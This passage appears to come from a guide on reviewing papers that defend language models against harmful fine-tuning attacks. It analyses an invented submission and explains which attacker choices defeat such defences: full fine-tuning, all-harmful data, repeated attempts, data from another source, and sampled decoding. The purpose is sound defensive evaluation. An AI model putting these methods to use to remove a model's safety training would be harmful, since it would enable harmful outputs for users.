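The rule protects groups that can't afford another round of training, but in this field some of the most useful checks on a defence take only minutes of computing time. It would be a pity to reject a paper for lacking one that the researchers could have run the same day. A better rule might allow requests for quick checks that bear directly on the main claim.

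### An invented submission

Suppose a group submits a defence for developers to apply before they release a model. The group tests it on one seven-billion-parameter model. In the attack, the group uses LoRA to train the model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. The harmful examples come from the same collection as those used to prepare the defence. The group uses one random seed and judges the results with one open classifier. The harmful score is 36 without the defence and 12 with it, and accuracy on the customer's task hardly changes. In the abstract, the group claims that the defence protects both open-weight models and fine-tuning services.

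Those are separate claims, and the gaps affect them differently. In this table, a gap "defeats" a claim if it means the experiment no longer supports that claim, though the claim might still be true.

| Gap | Claim about open weights | Claim about services |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | Narrows it to similar models | Narrows it to similar models |
| LoRA only | Defeats it, because the attacker can train every parameter | Narrows it to services that use LoRA |
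| 10% harmful data only | Defeats it, because the attacker can use nothing but harmful data | Narrows it to uploads of similar size and content |
| Attack data from the defender's source | Defeats it | Defeats it |
| One seed | Defeats it, because the attacker can try again | Narrows it to a single attempt |
| One judge | Undecided until people read a sample of the answers | Undecided until people read a sample of the answers |

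The claim about open weights fails for several independent reasons. To address them all, the group would need to run much longer attacks and attacks designed for this particular defence, as well as using full fine-tuning and a higher harmful ratio. If it lacks the resources for that, it should drop the claim.

The one fatal gap in the service claim is the shared source of data. To measure its effect, the group could attack the defended and undefended models again with harmful examples from another collection. The group has already done the safety training, so this would take two more fine-tuning jobs, or about 0.2 hours at the speeds in the Booster paper.

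Using one seed is a less serious problem here than it looks, because the defence lowered the score by 24 points. Even if the scores varied as much as in Fraser and colleagues' most variable case, where the standard deviation was 3.9 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 3.9 × √2, or about 5.5 points. The improvement is more than four times that. If it had been only six points, the group would have needed about four runs of each method to claim an improvement.

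However, the calculation uses a standard deviation taken from other models, and it accounts for chance in the comparison but not for an attacker who picks the best of several attempts. Running more seeds would therefore be worthwhile even with a 24-point gain, as the retests of RepNoise showed.

Problems with the judge could invalidate both claims or neither, depending on whether the 12 reflects refusals or gibberish. Someone could check this by reading perhaps 50 answers from each model. The group could also run a second classifier on the saved answers, which would require no further training.

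A careful reviewer would ask how the model chose its words during the test, which the table doesn't show. With greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next token. Deployed models usually sample, so less probable tokens sometimes appear. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* (2026) reports that, after an attack, Booster looks safe under greedy decoding but fails under sampling. The attack moves probability from refusing tokens to complying ones, but a refusing token remains the most probable, so greedy decoding doesn't reveal the change.

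A simplified example shows how much this can hide. Suppose that the first token decides whether the model refuses, and that after the attack it refuses with probability 0.6. Greedy decoding then gives a refusal every time and a perfect safety score. With sampling, the model complies 40% of the time, and someone who asks the same question five times gets at least one harmful answer with probability

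1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

If the invented group used only greedy decoding, its score of 12 could be badly misleading for a service whose customers can repeat a question as often as they like.

The reviewer might also ask for a simple baseline. *Panacea*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights could undo its harmful behaviour, although the model then did the customer's task less well. A provider could add such noise after every fine-tuning job, so a defence that is harder to apply should offer a better combination of safety and accuracy than random noise.

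Most of these requests are cheap. On the Booster paper's timings, the extra training would take:

| Experiment | Extra training | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data from a second source | Two fine-tuning jobs | 0.2 |
| Harmful ratios of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 1 | Eight fine-tuning jobs | 0.8 |
| Four more seeds, including the safety training | Four complete runs of each method | 10.4 |
| Second judge and a sample for people to read | None | 0 |

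That comes to 11.4 hours on one graphics card, plus the time to generate and score the answers. A reviewer can reasonably ask for all of it. Repeating the work on a 70-billion-parameter model would be a much heavier demand, and it isn't necessary if the group says it tested only a small model.

The paper should be rejected as submitted, because its experiment supports neither claim in the abstract. The evidence supports a much narrower claim. In one run, the defence lowered the harmful score by 24 points when a provider used LoRA to fine-tune a model of this size on 1,000 uploaded examples, a tenth of which were harmful and resembled the defender's own data. Whether that is worth publishing depends on how original the method is. A reviewer who thinks it isn't worth publishing should object that the result is too small to matter, not that the attack is unrealistic.

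Running the attack with a second source of data could change the decision. If the defence still lowered the harmful score by 20 points, and the group removed the claim about open weights from the abstract, the paper would have a modest but defensible result about fine-tuning services. If the benefit shrank to three points, more seeds and better judges wouldn't make the paper acceptable, because the defence would protect against little more than attacks that use its own data set.
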